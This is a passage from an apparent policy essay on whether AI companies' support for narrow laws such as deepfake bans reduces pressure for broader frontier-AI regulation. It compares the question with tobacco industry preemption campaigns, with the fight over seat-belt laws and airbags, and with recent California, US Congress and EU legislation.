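The polls also give companies reason to doubt that endorsing a law wins much goodwill. In the Verasight survey, 43 percent said that AI companies' proposals for regulating their own industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9 percent said mainly to protect the public. A third said they did not know enough to judge. Suspicious voters might take a company's support for a law as a sign that the law is weak. The company would then do better to stay quiet and let legislators take the credit.

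### Tobacco and sales to minors

Companies may make concessions even when there is little evidence that concessions work. Chater (2023), in *Where next behavioral public policy*, claims that corporations have long promoted measures aimed at individuals, "presumably hoping" that the public will accept them as an alternative to systemic change. For most industries this is a guess about motives, but the motives of American cigarette companies can be checked against millions of pages of internal papers that lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release.

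In *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs*, Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002) found from these papers that the industry began the programmes in the 1980s to forestall laws that would restrict its business. The programmes presented smoking as a choice for adults and said little about disease or advertising. Companies then cited the programmes when they fought taxes, smoke-free laws and limits on marketing. Landman and colleagues found no evidence that the programmes reduced smoking among young people.

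In a 1991 document, Joshua Slavitt of Philip Morris was unusually frank about the purpose of a youth programme run by the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association. He proposed measuring its success by fewer laws against the industry's sales and marketing, more laws in the industry's favour, and greater support from businesses, parents and teachers, but not by the number of teenagers who smoked.

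The tobacco industry also backed state laws against selling cigarettes to minors. Health campaigners wanted such laws too, and few politicians would oppose them, so they resemble today's deepfake laws. But the versions the industry preferred often included a clause that barred cities and counties from passing stricter rules. Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist who later turned against the industry, said it could not win at the local level, where health campaigners were strong, so it made overriding local power its first priority.

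By the end of 1998, about 30 states had laws that overrode some local tobacco rules. Some covered only sales to minors or marketing, and others blocked local restrictions on smoking in public places. In those states the industry got much of what it wanted from the legislature without having to persuade anyone to stop caring about tobacco, because local councils had no power to act even if their members were as worried as ever.

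Preemption is a different mechanism from the one in the experiments, and for AI it may be more important. A deepfake law without a preemption clause can block a frontier rule only by changing people's minds. A child-safety law that also overrode state rules on frontier models would block them directly, whatever the public thought. The content of any preemption clause therefore predicts whether a narrow law threatens broader regulation better than the number of companies endorsing the law does.

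The tobacco companies did not prevent stricter measures. No state had a comprehensive ban on smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars at the end of 2000, but half did ten years later. The federal tax on a pack of cigarettes rose to $1.01 in 2009, the year of the federal act that Philip Morris supported. The youth programmes and sales laws may have delayed these measures, but the documents can't show by how long. The documents are excellent evidence of what the industry's staff intended but weaker evidence of what the programmes achieved, since people who run a political campaign have a reason to tell their employers that it is working.

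### Seat-belt laws and airbags

American carmakers once had a chance to exchange a narrow law for a broader one under written government rules. Since the early 1970s they had resisted requirements for passive restraints, meaning airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people without any action on their part. The Reagan administration dropped the requirement in 1981, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it had not justified the decision.

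In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, issued a rule requiring carmakers to put passive restraints in some of their 1987 models and in all new cars from September 1989. The requirement would disappear if, by April 1989, states containing two-thirds of the American population passed laws that made people wear seat belts. Among other conditions, each state's law had to set a fine of at least $25 and let courts reduce the damages paid to people who had not worn a belt.

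Under this rule, a duty on drivers and passengers could replace a duty on manufacturers. Carmakers set up and funded a group called Traffic Safety Now, which spent tens of millions of dollars campaigning for state belt laws. New York had passed the first such law just before Dole announced her decision, and more than 30 states had one by the deadline.

The carmakers still failed to get the passive-restraint requirement dropped. Many states set a lower fine or left out the provision on damages, so their populations did not count towards the two-thirds. Some of this was deliberate. Insurance companies and safety campaigners wanted airbags as well as belt laws, and California wrote its law to lapse if the federal government used it to drop the requirement. The requirement took full effect in 1989, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

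Supporters of the stricter rule therefore accepted the concession but kept it from serving its purpose. They could do this because Dole had made the bargain public, with precise terms. Nobody has offered AI campaigners such a clear exchange, but they could do the same by supporting a narrow law only if its text left other regulation alone.

The carmakers' arguments for belt laws were also good. A belt law starts working at once in every car on the road, while airbags reach only people who buy new cars. Belt use rose from about 14 percent in 1984 to roughly half by 1990. A carmaker could sincerely have believed that belt laws were the better policy, although the industry supported them much more strongly once they could cancel a rule it disliked. Some carmakers later changed their minds about airbags. Chrysler, which had long opposed them, began fitting driver's airbags as standard in the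 late 1980s and advertised them.

### California, Congress and the European Union

California's record doesn't settle whether narrow AI laws reduce demand for broader ones. The state enacted a package of narrow laws in 2024 and a frontier rule, SB 53, in 2025. That sequence may suggest that narrow laws don't reduce demand for broader ones, or even that they make broader ones easier to pass. But without the narrow laws, California might have passed a stronger bill than SB 53. It might also have passed the same one, since Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had already given Senator Wiener a reason to ask for less.

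Six weeks after Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the Senate removed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort, had been concerned that the moratorium would endanger her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. That narrow law gave her a reason to protect the states' power to regulate AI in general, including frontier models, which is the opposite of what a company would want if it hoped narrow laws would reduce regulation. Blackburn had other concerns too, particularly children's safety online, and nearly every senator voted with her, so the Tennessee law can't have decided the outcome by itself.

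According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the EU law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. This looks like the bargain that preemptive accommodation describes, a popular ban in exchange for relief from more expensive duties.

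The order of events makes that reading less likely. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Large European companies had been asking for a delay for months. Legislators added the ban on intimate images later, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised pictures of real people and caused a public outcry. The ban therefore can't explain why the Commission wanted the delay. It could have made the final package easier to vote for, but showing this would require evidence that some legislators would otherwise have rejected the package.

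Even if the ban had caused the delay, the European sequence would be poor evidence about frontier rules, because the high-risk duties regulate uses of AI. They apply in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and so cover many more uses than a deepfake law does. The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models are separate and had applied since August 2025.

A larger comparison might do better, since dozens of American states have passed deepfake laws at different times. Researchers could check whether those states later did less to regulate frontier models. But a legislature keen to regulate AI will probably pass both kinds of law, which would make narrow laws appear to encourage broader ones even if they slightly discouraged them. Researchers would need states where a deepfake bill passed or failed for reasons unrelated to the legislature's interest in AI, such as a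 procedural deadline or a single vote. Few states have considered enough frontier bills to make that comparison useful.
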